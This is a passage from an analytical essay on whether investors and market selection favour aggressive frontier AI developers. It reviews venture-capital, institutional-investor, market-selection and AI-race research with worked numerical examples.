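In *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, Tian and Wang (2014) measured venture firms' tolerance for failure by how long they kept funding companies that they eventually wrote off, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Advantage of Tolerating Failure* explains. They then compared this measure with the number and influence of patents held by other companies that the same firms had backed and that later went public.

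Companies with more tolerant backers were significantly more innovative, and tolerance mattered most where the risk of failure was high. The effect was much stronger when the investor had invested early, and it lasted for years after the IPO, by which time venture capitalists have usually sold their shares. Tian and Wang tested whether tolerant investors simply pick more inventive companies and concluded that this didn't explain their results.

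The measure is less convincing as a gauge of appetite for risk. An investor may keep funding a struggling company because it still expects a recovery, or because a write-off would look bad while it is raising its next fund. Both would show up as tolerance. Tian and Wang found that capital shortages and career worries made venture firms less tolerant, and that less experienced firms were more exposed to both. Battistini and Haemmig (2014), in *Does failure tolerance matter*, add that young investors appeared to become more tolerant once money was easier to get. So tolerance seems to depend partly on an investor's circumstances, though money is also easier to get in a boom, when everybody is more optimistic.

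Strategic investors may be more patient than venture funds. *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, 2014) compared start-ups backed by the investment arms of large companies with start-ups backed by independent venture funds. The corporate-backed start-ups produced more patents, even though they were younger, riskier and less profitable. The result held when the researchers compared only similar companies that had gone public. The researchers suggest that corporate investors tolerate failure better and understand the technology better because it is close to their parent companies' business. The finding may not apply to frontier AI, because a developer that buys its computing power from its investor is in a very different position from a start-up backed by a corporate investment arm.

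Investors who tolerate failure do not necessarily favour aggressive development. Patents record inventions but don't measure whether a company tested its products properly. An investor who keeps funding a developer after a missed target could let it gamble on an untried method or, equally, postpone a release to finish a safety test. An impatient investor might well be more dangerous for a developer that is running behind schedule.

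### Do investors push founders into risk?

Venture funds depend on a few enormous successes. Broughman and Wansley (2023), in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, cite figures that Chris Dixon, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, published from the records of one large limited partner. About 6% of investments generated about 60% of the returns. In a successful fund, the best investment returned about 20 times its cost, and in the most successful funds, about 70 times. The most successful funds also had more losing investments than other funds. If a fund makes 20 equal investments, loses everything on 19 and gets back 60 times what it put into the last, it still triples its money.

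Broughman and Wansley also cite research on funds' alpha, the return beyond what standard pricing models predict. The quarter of venture funds with the most company-specific risk had an alpha of 2.55% every three months, compared with minus 1.6% for the quarter with the least. They read this as a reason to seek risk. However, the gap might partly be due to hindsight, because a single huge winner raises both a fund's average return and the measured spread of its returns.

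Venture capitalists could respond to these outcomes simply by choosing risky companies and leaving them alone, but Broughman and Wansley argue that they also use their influence after investing to persuade cautious founders to gamble, offering them favours in return. A founder who agrees can sell some shares early if the company grows, keep the top job if it struggles, and expect help finding a respectable exit if it fails.

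Part of the persuasion comes from the terms of the shares. Venture capitalists usually buy preferred stock with a liquidation preference. If the company is sold, this lets them take back what they invested before the founders get anything. If the sale price is high enough, they give up this right and take their percentage of the proceeds instead.

Suppose a fund has paid $100 million for half of a company and the founder owns the other half. A buyer offers $150 million. The alternative is a plan with a 30% chance of making the company worth $1,200 million and a 70% chance of making it worthless. The fund would get $100 million from the sale but an average of $180 million from the plan (0.3 × 600), so it prefers the plan.

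The founder has no other wealth and the same square-root utility as the founder in the earlier example. If everyone held ordinary shares, the founder would get $75 million from the sale, for a utility of 8.66. The gamble has an expected utility of 7.35 (0.3 × √600), so the founder would sell. The liquidation preference protects the fund against a disappointing sale by cutting the founder's proceeds to $50 million, for a utility of 7.07, so the founder would rather gamble.

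Cash in the bank can also make a founder prefer the gamble. If the founder already had $10 million elsewhere, then even with ordinary shares the sale would score 9.22 (√85) and the gamble 9.62 (0.3 × √610 + 0.7 × √10). This is why a venture capitalist who wants a founder to take risks might let the founder sell a few shares early.

The older view, which Broughman and Wansley call the monitor model, reverses the roles. Its main proponents, including the economists William Sahlman, Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner and the lawyer Ronald Gilson, thought that founders might waste investors' money or conceal bad news. Investors guard against this by paying founders mainly in shares, releasing money in stages of perhaps one or two years, sitting on the board and replacing founders who do badly. Sahlman and Gilson noticed that paying founders in shares could tempt them to take too much risk, and expected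 investors on the board to restrain them.

Investors have certainly given up some of the tools that monitors would need. According to the figures that Broughman and Wansley collect:

- The share of start-up boards that venture capitalists controlled after the first major funding round fell from 37.3% in 2002 to 10.1% in 2017.
- Start-ups sold 46% of their equity on average in that round in 2002, but 30% in 2019.
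- A study from the mid-1990s found that 40% of founders who ran their companies lost the job within forty months. Among companies that first raised venture money between 2004 and 2014, about 15% had replaced the founder within four years.
- Fewer than 10% of venture-backed IPOs in the 1990s and 2000s gave some shareholders, usually founders, extra votes. The share later rose to around 30%.

None of this shows that investors asked for more risk in return. Venture capitalists had far more money to invest than before and may just have been competing for popular founders. Bill Gurley of the venture firm Benchmark thinks his colleagues neglect governance for fear of losing the next big company. Cheap cloud computing also lets funds invest small amounts in many start-ups without watching any closely. Large late-stage companies often have so many investors that they struggle to act together.

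Broughman and Wansley accept that competition matters, but ask why investors don't compete by paying more for their shares. They answer that a higher price leaves the founder owning more of a risky company, which a risk-averse founder doesn't want, so job security and the chance to sell some shares early are a better offer. This could be right, but founders may also enjoy being in charge, in which case they would ask for control whatever they thought about risk.

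Venture capitalists' descriptions of their own work fit the monitor model better. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 87% said they gave their companies strategic advice, and they reported spending an average of 18 hours a week working with companies they had funded. They also said they were relatively inflexible about board control and liquidation preferences. These answers are hard to weigh, because few investors would tell a survey that they had stopped paying attention. Strategic advice could also mean advice to take more risk.

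Comparing the terms offered to richer and poorer founders could help test the two explanations. If investors offer protection to make cautious founders braver, they should offer the most to founders who have everything tied up in one company, and less to someone who has already sold a company for a fortune. If they offer it because they are competing for founders, the rich and famous founder should get the best terms. If Broughman and Wansley are right, board records should show investors proposing the riskier plan and founders hesitating, and companies whose founders have sold some of their shares should take bigger risks than similar companies whose founders haven't. Broughman and Wansley support their theory with a formal model and with cases such as Uber, WeWork and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Investors failed to stop misconduct in those cases, but that could be because they monitored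 weakly or because they wanted more risk.

The strategies that Broughman and Wansley describe are close to aggressive development. One is "blitzscaling", which includes launching unfinished products and neglecting legal compliance to grow quickly. Another is selling an illegal product in the hope that its popularity will change the law. They point out that outsiders bear part of the risk without a say in the bargain. If the theory applies to frontier developers, it applies best to a founder who is cautious about their own money. Investors don't need to persuade a founder to take risks if the founder is already rich or wants to build the technology first for other reasons.

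### The institutions behind the funds

If limited partners differ in their appetite for risk, those differences could determine which venture funds exist. Lerner, Schoar and Wongsunwai (2007), in *Smart Institutions, Foolish Choices*, found very large differences in limited partners' returns from private equity, including venture capital. University and charitable endowments earned nearly 21% a year more than the average investor.

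The earlier working paper by Lerner, Schoar and Wong (2005) put the lead at nearly 14%. It covered 417 limited partners and 1,398 funds raised between 1991 and 2001. The funds that endowments chose returned 20% a year on average, compared with 8% for public pension funds, 5% for company pension funds and minus 3% for banks. The endowments' lead came entirely from venture capital. Their early-stage venture funds returned 35% a year, while those that banks chose lost 14%.

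Endowments might have earned more simply because they took more risk. Lerner and colleagues checked this by comparing how widely each group's returns varied. Endowments' returns were among the more variable, but only because of a few very large winners. When Lerner and colleagues left out the best-performing quarter of all funds, endowments had the least variable returns of any group. This test removes the outcomes that a risk-taker hopes for, so it can't show that endowments disliked risk. But if a larger appetite for risk explained their higher returns, one would expect them to have had unusually bad losers too, and the test shows that they didn't. Lerner and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule out differences in risk that their data didn't capture.

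Skill and access explain more of the differences between investors than appetite for risk does. When a fund manager raised a new fund, endowments reinvested about half the time, and the funds they returned to did much better than the ones they declined. Public pension funds showed a weaker form of this pattern, and other investors didn't show it at all. Sensoy, Wang and Weisbach (2014), in *Limited partner performance and the maturing of the private equity industry*, used a much larger sample of 14,380 investments by 1,852 limited partners. They attributed most of the endowments' early lead to better access to the top venture funds, and found that endowments no longer outperformed in funds started between 1999 and 2006. If the lead had come from a stable difference in appetite for risk, it should have lasted.

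Some differences between individual institutions persist beyond luck. *Measuring Institutional Investors' Skill at Making Private Equity Investments* estimates that a limited partner who is one standard deviation more skilful earns 1 to 2 percentage points more a year, and 2 to 4.5 points more in venture capital. This too is a difference in ability, though a pension fund that picks poor managers may look timid or reckless, depending on the managers.

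An institution's portfolio also reflects the risk in its other income. Lo, Matveyev and Zeume (2025) examined tax filings from 374,351 American nonprofit organisations in *The Risk, Reward, and Asset Allocation of Nonprofit Endowment Funds* and found that they use their endowments to offset that risk. A charity whose donations collapse in recessions has good reason to hold safe bonds, even if it is as willing to take risks as a university with steady fees. Comparing their portfolios alone would wrongly suggest that the charity is more risk-averse.

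The limited-partner studies contain evidence that some institutions pursue goals other than profit. Public pension funds got particularly poor returns from fund managers in their own state, which Lerner and colleagues link to political pressure to invest locally. Banks may back a buyout fund in the hope of lending to the companies it buys. A pension fund that will accept lower returns to please local politicians could in principle accept them from a more careful AI developer. But voters and officials support local jobs, and it's much less clear who would lobby a pension fund on behalf of people harmed by an AI system.

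Mutual funds face a different constraint, because their own investors can usually withdraw money on any day. Chernenko, Lerner and Zeng (2021), in *Mutual Funds as Venture Capitalists?*, studied the contracts under which these funds invest in unicorns. Mutual funds were less well represented on boards than venture firms. Funding rounds that included them gave investors stronger rights to get their money back and stronger protection if the company went public at a disappointing price. A fund that may need cash at short notice would want these terms even if it loved risk, so they aren't clear evidence of caution. The findings suggest that when mutual funds join a developer's funding round, they protect their ability to get their money out and leave supervision to other investors.

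### Policies and votes on AI

Large institutions that own shares in Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon can express their views more publicly, by voting on proposals at annual meetings. In December 2024 Microsoft's shareholders voted on a proposal for a report on the risks that improper use of data in building AI poses to the company's operations, its finances and public welfare. About 36% of the votes were in favour, which is high for a proposal that management opposes.

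Those shareholders' motives are hard to determine. The proposal combined financial risk and external harm, so someone worried only about copyright lawsuits would have voted the same way as someone worried about harm to the public. Because a report costs a company little, voting for one doesn't show how much profit an investor would give up to prevent harm. An investor may also vote against a report only because they think the company already discloses enough.

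The vote totals at Meta and Alphabet need correcting before they can be used to measure institutions' views, because the founders hold shares that carry ten votes each. If founders control 60% of the votes and oppose a proposal that wins 15% overall, then 37.5% of everyone else's votes supported it. Microsoft and Amazon give each share one vote, so comparing the four companies' totals directly would make the other shareholders of Meta and Alphabet seem less concerned than they are.

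Investors' stated policies on AI are easier to find than votes that match them. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, published its expectations on responsible AI in 2023. It wants boards to take responsibility for AI, companies to be transparent about how they use it, and managers to assess risks thoroughly. Universal-owner theory predicts roughly these requests from a fund with shares in thousands of companies. But the fund's largest shareholdings at the end of 2024 were Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, and a fund that closely follows a market index will invest heavily in these companies whether or not they meet its expectations. Its holdings therefore don't show whether it acts on its policy, which could have an effect only through its votes and its private conversations with companies.

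The largest index managers have been reluctant to use their votes on social questions. In the 2024 American season Vanguard, one of the two largest, supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it considered. Vanguard's funds own shares in nearly every listed company, yet this record fits the earlier arithmetic on fees better than it fits universal-owner theory. However, Vanguard usually said it opposed such proposals because they were too prescriptive or didn't address a material financial risk to the company. A manager that applies that test will reject a proposal about harm to outsiders whether or not the manager tolerates the harm, because it treats the harm as irrelevant to the vote.

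### Losing money and harming others

Researchers have measured some differences between investors well. Early-stage venture capitalists state higher target returns than late-stage ones. Venture firms vary in how long they fund failing companies, and they now control far fewer boards than they did twenty years ago. Different types of limited partners got very different returns in the 1990s. But the appetite link in the argument about capital markets requires investors to differ in what they will pay when they agree about the odds, and none of these studies held beliefs about the odds constant. I expect venture funds to accept more financial risk than pension funds or banks do when investing directly, mainly because of how they are paid, but I infer this more from their incentives than from measurements.

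None of them measured tolerance of external harm either. Tian and Wang's measure concerns only the money a venture firm loses when it writes off a start-up. The survey's questions about risk concerned the return investors required for bearing it themselves. An investor could therefore score as highly tolerant or as timid on both measures, whether or not they cared about a product injuring strangers.

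To measure directly how much investors mind harm to outsiders, a researcher would have to offer them stakes in two developers with the same chance of success and the same payoffs, one of which had skipped a test that protects outsiders. The measure would be the discount investors demanded on that developer. The researcher would also have to persuade them that the harm would never lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers, because otherwise a purely selfish investor would demand a discount too.

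## Ask whether markets favour risk-takers over time

Markets could fill up with risk-takers even if no investor preferred risk, simply because bold investors and firms grew while cautious ones shrank. Economists call this process market selection, and they first studied it to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a firm survives if it makes a profit, whatever its managers intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on random roads, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road would still be moving, and an observer might mistake them for good planners. Milton Friedman gave the argument its best-known form in 1953, in a passage that Blume and Easley (2002) quote in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*. Friedman wrote that a business that happens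 to act like a profit-maximiser will prosper and expand, while any other will lose resources and can survive only if outsiders add more. On this argument, economists could assume that firms maximise profit even if no manager does the calculation.

Alchian made a weaker claim than Friedman. He argued that a firm needs only some profit to survive, so it has to beat its actual rivals, not an ideal firm. He also thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more often profits go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than the careful.

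Even a long record of success may be luck. In an example that Alchian took from the mathematician Émile Borel, a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. To judge whether an old firm is skilful, we would need to know how many firms started and how much each risked. Other firms tend to copy the successful ones without knowing this, so a habit of taking big risks could spread because a few lucky firms had it.

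### Why over-bettors top the list of the richest

Suppose people can bet repeatedly, at even money, on an event that happens 60% of the time. Cautious bettors stake 20% of their wealth each round and bold bettors stake 50%.

A win multiplies a cautious bettor's wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8, so each round multiplies it by 1.04 on average (0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8). Because the rounds are independent, mean wealth after 20 rounds is 1.04²⁰, or 2.19, times the starting wealth. Each round multiplies a bold bettor's wealth by 1.1 on average (0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), so mean wealth after 20 rounds is 1.1²⁰, or 6.73, times the starting wealth.

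The median outcome, however, favours the cautious bettor. The median number of wins in 20 rounds is 12, and the order of wins and losses doesn't matter, so the median cautious bettor ends with 1.2¹² × 0.8⁸, or 1.50 times the starting wealth, and the median bold bettor with 1.5¹² × 0.5⁸, or 0.51 times. One win and one loss leave a cautious bettor with 96% of their money but a bold bettor with 75%, so the bold bettor needs many more wins than losses to break even.

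| Wins out of 20 | Chance of at least this many | Cautious bettor's final wealth | Bold bettor's final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 60% | 1.50 | 0.51 |
| 14 | 25% | 3.37 | 4.56 |
| 16 | 5% | 7.57 | 41.1 |
| 18 | 0.4% | 17.0 | 369 |

A bold bettor ends up poorer than they started 58% of the time, and beats a cautious bettor with the same number of wins only 25% of the time. But a cautious bettor who won all 20 rounds would have 38 times their starting wealth, less than a bold bettor would have after winning 16. If 1,000 people of each type played, about 96 of the richest 100 would be bold, so someone who looked only at those 100 would conclude that staking half one's wealth was a good strategy. Roughly 5% of the bold bettors would hold 70% of the bold group's money.

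Betting boldly is an excellent strategy for an investor who can back all 1,000 bettors, because the investor earns close to the mean return. Diversified shareholders and venture funds are in roughly this position.

If the game went on for long enough, most of the richest people would be cautious bettors. After 200 rounds, they would fill about three-quarters of the top 100, though the richest person would almost certainly still be a bold bettor. After 1,000 rounds, nearly everyone in the top 100 would be cautious.

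A stake of 20% makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. It maximises the average logarithm of the growth in each round, 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f), where f is the fraction staked. The maximum is where 0.6/(1 + f) equals 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, a survey of the theory, call this way of choosing the stake the Kelly rule. Staking more than about 39% makes the typical fortune shrink. Staking too little also slows growth, and a bettor who risked only 5% a round would have a median fortune of 1.19 times the starting amount after 20 rounds.

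### Which investors keep their wealth

In the betting example, the odds stay at even money however much people bet, but in a financial market, prices depend on what everyone else is buying. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that something like the Kelly rule still wins there. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) reports their finding that if everyone saves at the same rate, investors who maximise the expected logarithm of their next outcome eventually own everything. If nobody follows that rule, the most accurate forecasters don't necessarily come out ahead.

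A forecasting error can even help an investor by offsetting too much caution. Suppose a bettor dislikes risk so much that they would stake only 5% of their wealth if they knew the true odds. If they wrongly believed that the bet won 80% of the time, they would stake 17%, and their median wealth after 20 rounds would rise from 1.19 to 1.48 times what they started with. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) found a similar effect among investors who misjudge how variable returns are. These investors take excessive risk and spend more, yet they can earn more on average than rational investors who dislike risk about equally, and will almost certainly end up with a large share of total wealth.

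Their model assumes that the mistaken investors don't affect prices. Blume and Easley object in their survey that such investors aren't really trading with anyone. If they came to dominate a real market, prices would reflect their mistakes and better-informed investors could profit from them.

Sandroni allowed for this and reached a conclusion closer to Friedman's. Blume and Easley then extended the result to a wide class of economies in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). They assumed that total output stays within fixed limits and that markets are complete, meaning that for every possible future, people can buy a claim that pays out if it happens. Under those conditions, who survives depends only on how accurate investors' beliefs are and how patient they are, not on their attitudes to risk.

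An example with two investors who start out equal shows the reasoning. One correctly believes that an event has a 60% chance of happening in each round, and the other believes 80%. Each trades consumption in futures they think unlikely for more in futures they think likely. With logarithmic utility, each investor's consumption in any future is proportional to the probability they gave it. If the event happens in 12 of the first 20 rounds, the overconfident investor will have given that exact sequence 12% as much probability as the accurate investor did (0.8¹² × 0.2⁸ divided by 0.6¹² × 0.4⁸), and so consumes 12% as much. After 100 rounds in which the event happens 60 times, the figure is about 0.003%.

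If both investors disliked risk much more, with relative risk aversion (a standard measure) at 4 instead of the logarithmic investor's 1, the overconfident one would still have 59% as much as the accurate one after 20 rounds and 7% after 100. A stronger dislike of risk slows the decline but doesn't stop it. But if the overconfident investor were sufficiently more patient, valuing each round's consumption at 99% of the previous round's while the accurate investor valued it at 88%, the overconfident one would eventually own nearly everything.

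Ideal markets would therefore gradually weed out investors who overrate aggressive AI developers' chances, but not investors who judge those chances correctly and enjoy risk.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Blume and Easley show that it can fail if people can't trade claims on every possible future. Optimists may bid an asset up so high that rational investors choose to spend more now and save less. That choice is sensible for each of them, but over time it leaves the optimists with the wealth. Kogan, Ross and colleagues found that markets select for accurate forecasts if either total resources or relative risk aversion stays within limits, and that the result can't be extended much beyond those cases.

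It can also fail if people's preferences are more complicated than standard models assume. Those models use one number for both how much people dislike risk and how reluctant they are to shift spending between years. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) separates the two. For a broad range of plausible values of each, investors with less accurate beliefs came to dominate or survived alongside better forecasters.

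QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a set of lecture notes on Borovička's paper, gives formulas for how optimistic an investor can be and still survive in the market. Suppose total output varies by about 2% a year, everyone has a relative risk aversion of 5, and expected returns have no effect on how much people save. An investor who overestimates annual growth by less than about 0.18 percentage points eventually owns nearly everything, while a rival who forecasts growth correctly is left with almost nothing. If the error is between 0.18 and 1.6 points, both survive. Above 1.6 points, the optimist eventually loses nearly everything. The accurate investor is so wary of risk that anyone willing to hold more of the risky asset earns a large premium. A mild optimist gains from that premium, but an extreme optimist takes on so much risk that swings in wealth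 do more damage than the premium can offset.

### Firms that last are often not the most profitable

Friedman's argument was about firms, and it has a problem when profits are uncertain. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modelled a firm whose earnings fluctuate at random and which fails when its cash runs out. The owners' profit is the money they withdraw, and they value money now above money later. Keeping more cash in the firm protects it against a run of losses, but each extra dollar protects it less than the one before. Owners who maximise profit therefore set a ceiling on the firm's reserves and withdraw everything above it. Because reserves never exceed that ceiling, a long enough run of losses can bankrupt the firm. Dutta and Radner prove that this eventually happens with certainty, and that the average time until it does is finite.

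A firm that pays out less may never fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm has $50 billion in cash and earns $10 billion a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 billion. If it pays its owners a steady $w billion a year, Dutta and Radner's formula gives it a probability of never failing of 1 − exp(−2 × (10 − w) × 50 / 400), where 400 is the variance of its earnings. That probability is 71% if it pays out $5 billion a year, 39% if it pays out $8 billion, and zero if it pays out all $10 billion. If enough new firms choose to hoard cash, almost all the firms that survive for a long time will be firms that didn't maximise profit.

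Investors would refuse to fund such firms if every promising firm were equally productive, but some are more productive than others. If investors demand a return of 8% and a firm could earn them 12%, its managers can use the difference for other purposes and still raise money. Dutta and Radner conclude that competition for capital forces every firm to maximise profit only if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. A hostile takeover could also discipline managers who keep too much cash, though a costly one might not be worth attempting.

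How much risk the profit-maximising firm takes depends on its reserves. When it is nearly out of cash, it behaves as if it cared only about survival. As its reserves grow, it accepts more risk, and at the ceiling it picks the project with the highest average earnings, however volatile. The indebted firm discussed earlier had the opposite incentive because its lenders would share the loss. Dutta and Radner's firm has no lenders, so its owners lose all their future income if it fails.

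The model suggests that capital markets can leave a productive developer room to be careful, but not that they reward care. Cash reserves help a firm survive longer, whereas spending to prevent harm to outsiders may not benefit the firm.

Raising outside money changes which firms survive. When Blume and Easley (2002) modelled firms that could grow only by reinvesting their own earnings, profit-maximisers pushed out the others. When they added a capital market, firms grew or shrank with the wealth of the investors who favoured them. If investors with mistaken beliefs grew richer, which can happen in incomplete markets, they could keep unprofitable firms going indefinitely.

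### When the most optimistic buyers set the price

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977), the economist Edward Miller described another way markets can favour optimists. Investors who think a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Where short selling is difficult, pessimists can only stay away, so the price depends on the most optimistic investors. Private companies are hard to short because their shares rarely change hands and there are few to borrow.

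Suppose investors value a cautious and an aggressive developer at $500 billion each on average. Their estimates range evenly from $400 billion to $600 billion for the cautious one, and from $200 billion to $800 billion for the aggressive one, whose future is harder to predict. If each company needs money from only the most optimistic tenth of investors, the cautious one sells at $580 billion and the aggressive one at $740 billion. The aggressive developer gets the higher price because investors disagree more about its value, even though none of them likes risk.

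This advantage shrinks, and can reverse, as the company needs more money. If each developer has to attract 40% of investors, the aggressive one sells for $560 billion and the cautious one for $520 billion. If each has to attract 60%, it must win over some of the pessimists, and the aggressive developer sells for less, $440 billion against $480 billion. Optimists should therefore matter most in early funding rounds, and less when a developer needs tens of billions at once. Experienced investors may also realise that winning an auction for shares probably means they were too optimistic, and so bid less.

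Anthropic's listing should weaken the effect as its shares become easier to borrow and short. Easier short selling can correct a price based on overly optimistic profit forecasts, but it can't make the price reflect harm to outsiders. Someone who thinks AI will harm outsiders but the company will still prosper would expect to lose money by shorting its shares.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers cases where several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges its value with some error. The action happens if any one of them thinks it worthwhile, so the person who overestimates its value most decides for the group. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release, there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one will release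 it. With ten developers, the chance is 65%. It is lower if developers tend to make the same mistakes, for instance because they rely on the same tests.

The curse applies to investors too, though usually in a weaker form. An investor with $10 million can't single-handedly keep a frontier developer going when everyone else thinks that unwise, but one the size of Amazon might be able to. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who can act alone should give weight to others' decisions to hold back, and sometimes defer to the group. An investor paid to spot what others have missed will find this advice hard to follow.

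### How well the theory fits frontier AI

These models all deal with financial risk, so they apply to aggressive AI development only where putting speed above precaution also makes a developer's commercial results more uncertain. That link is plausible but may not always hold.

The theorems about investors probably apply least to AI. They describe the very long run in markets far more complete than those for AI. In AI markets, investors can't buy claims on most of the futures they disagree about. The largest backers also earn most of their money elsewhere, so a wrong judgement about AI would take years to noticeably reduce their wealth. Selection among investors is therefore unlikely to remove over-optimism before the important decisions about frontier AI have been made.

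The betting example fits better because frontier developers make so few large bets. If a developer makes one company-sized bet a year, 20 rounds take two decades, and even then most of the richest bettors are over-bettors. With five cautious and five bold bettors instead of a thousand of each, the richest of the ten would be bold about 64% of the time, even though the typical bold bettor would have lost half their money. The success of a handful of developers is therefore very weak evidence that their approach to risk was wise.

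But developers share some of their luck. They all do well if demand for AI grows and badly if investors lose interest. If all ten bettors faced the same wins and losses, a bold one would finish richest only 25% of the time. Real developers fall between these two cases, so boldness gives less of an advantage in finishing richest than the example with independent bets suggests.

Profit and survival are also less closely linked when a market has few firms. Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power can outlast its competitors by giving up some profit, for example by selling below cost, if this hurts them more than it hurts the firm itself. A model with thousands of small firms doesn't include this kind of strategic behaviour.

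Shared hazards are a more serious obstacle to markets weeding out recklessness. Selection depends on relative success, so a careless firm shrinks only if its carelessness hurts it more than its rivals. Selection should discourage ordinary accidents, because the resulting lawsuits and lost customers mainly hurt the firm responsible. But a catastrophe that ruins every developer doesn't change their relative positions. Suppose each bold bettor had a 1% chance per round of ending the game and wiping out everyone's wealth. With five bold bettors and 20 rounds, the game would end early 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and the cautious bettors would gain no advantage from playing safe.

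When the risk is extinction, market selection slightly favours investors who ignore it. An investor who correctly expects a 1% yearly risk of extinction has less reason to save than one who ignores the danger, just as a more impatient investor would. If both survive, the investor who ignored the danger will have saved more. Under the assumptions of the complete-markets theorem, with logarithmic utility and investors who are otherwise alike, that investor would be consuming 22% more than the other after 20 years.

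Outside money can also cancel the penalty for over-betting. If a backer refunded half of every loss, a bold bettor's median wealth after 20 rounds would rise from 0.51 to 13 times the starting amount (1.5¹² × 0.75⁸), well above the cautious bettor's 3.8 on the same terms. Real investors demand shares in return, so the founders would own less of the company, but it would keep its staff and chips and continue to grow. Friedman treated outside money as an exception that could keep a failing business alive for a while. Developers that lose billions every quarter rely on it routinely, so their survival depends on investors' willingness to cover the next loss. This dependence would favour aggressive developers only if investors covered their losses more readily than those of cautious developers with similar prospects.

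## Add competition between AI developers

If competition already pushes every developer to go as fast as it can, its investors' appetite for risk may hardly matter. A developer with cautious owners would race anyway, because it would lose the market to a competitor if it held back. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of AI races that help to test this idea. The models treat each developer as a single decision-maker, so studying the effect of investors means changing what that decision-maker stands to win or lose.

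### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

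A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is called enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, explains enmity as how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. A team with e = 1 finds them equally bad, while one with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning is worth es more to it than losing, so the expected gain is esd/μ. But the cut also lowers its payoff by d if it would have won anyway. With n teams, that happens one time in n, so the expected loss is d/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(ne), or choose full safety if this is above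 1. With μ = 4 and e = 1, five teams choose a safety level of 0.8, so the risk of disaster is 20%. Ten teams choose 0.4, so the risk is 60%.

Now suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win by dropping its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up and losing is worth s(1 − e), so it has no reason to do this as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose safety as high as Δ/e and still win, but this is very low when the race is close. The risk in the same example, averaged over all possible capabilities, is 45% with five teams and 65% with ten.

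These examples match the main results of *Racing to the precipice*. More teams and more enmity raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill (a low μ). More surprisingly, information about rivals also raises it.

A shareholder's portfolio can produce enmity even without hostile feelings. A shareholder who owns shares in only one developer gets nothing if a rival wins or if there is a disaster, so their e is 1. Someone who owns equal stakes in all the developers has an e of 0. Risk appetite in the strict sense doesn't affect what the first shareholder wants, because with only two possible payoffs, bold and timid investors both prefer whatever gives their developer the best chance of winning safely.

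### Racing for a prize of negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, which raises both total speed and the risk of doom once AGI arrives. Past a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

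An invented example, much simpler than their model, behaves in the same way. Each firm has an existing business worth D = $500 billion, and the first to reach AGI gains a prize of V = $1,000 billion. AGI may cause a catastrophe that would destroy every firm's business. The chance of this equals a, the share of its resources that the winner put into speed. Firms discount the future at 10% a year.

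Reaching AGI is worth V(1 − a) − Da to the firm that does it. Putting a little more into speed also makes the firm's AGI more dangerous, so the marginal gain is V − 2a(V + D). But reaching AGI ends the race, so the firm gives up U, the expected value of staying in it. Each firm raises a until the marginal gain equals U.

If U is zero, a equals V/(2(V + D)), or one third. When someone reaches AGI, each of n firms then expects to gain $667 billion divided by n and to lose $167 billion. The gain equals the loss when there are four firms. For other values of V and D, the threshold in this example is 2 + V/D firms.

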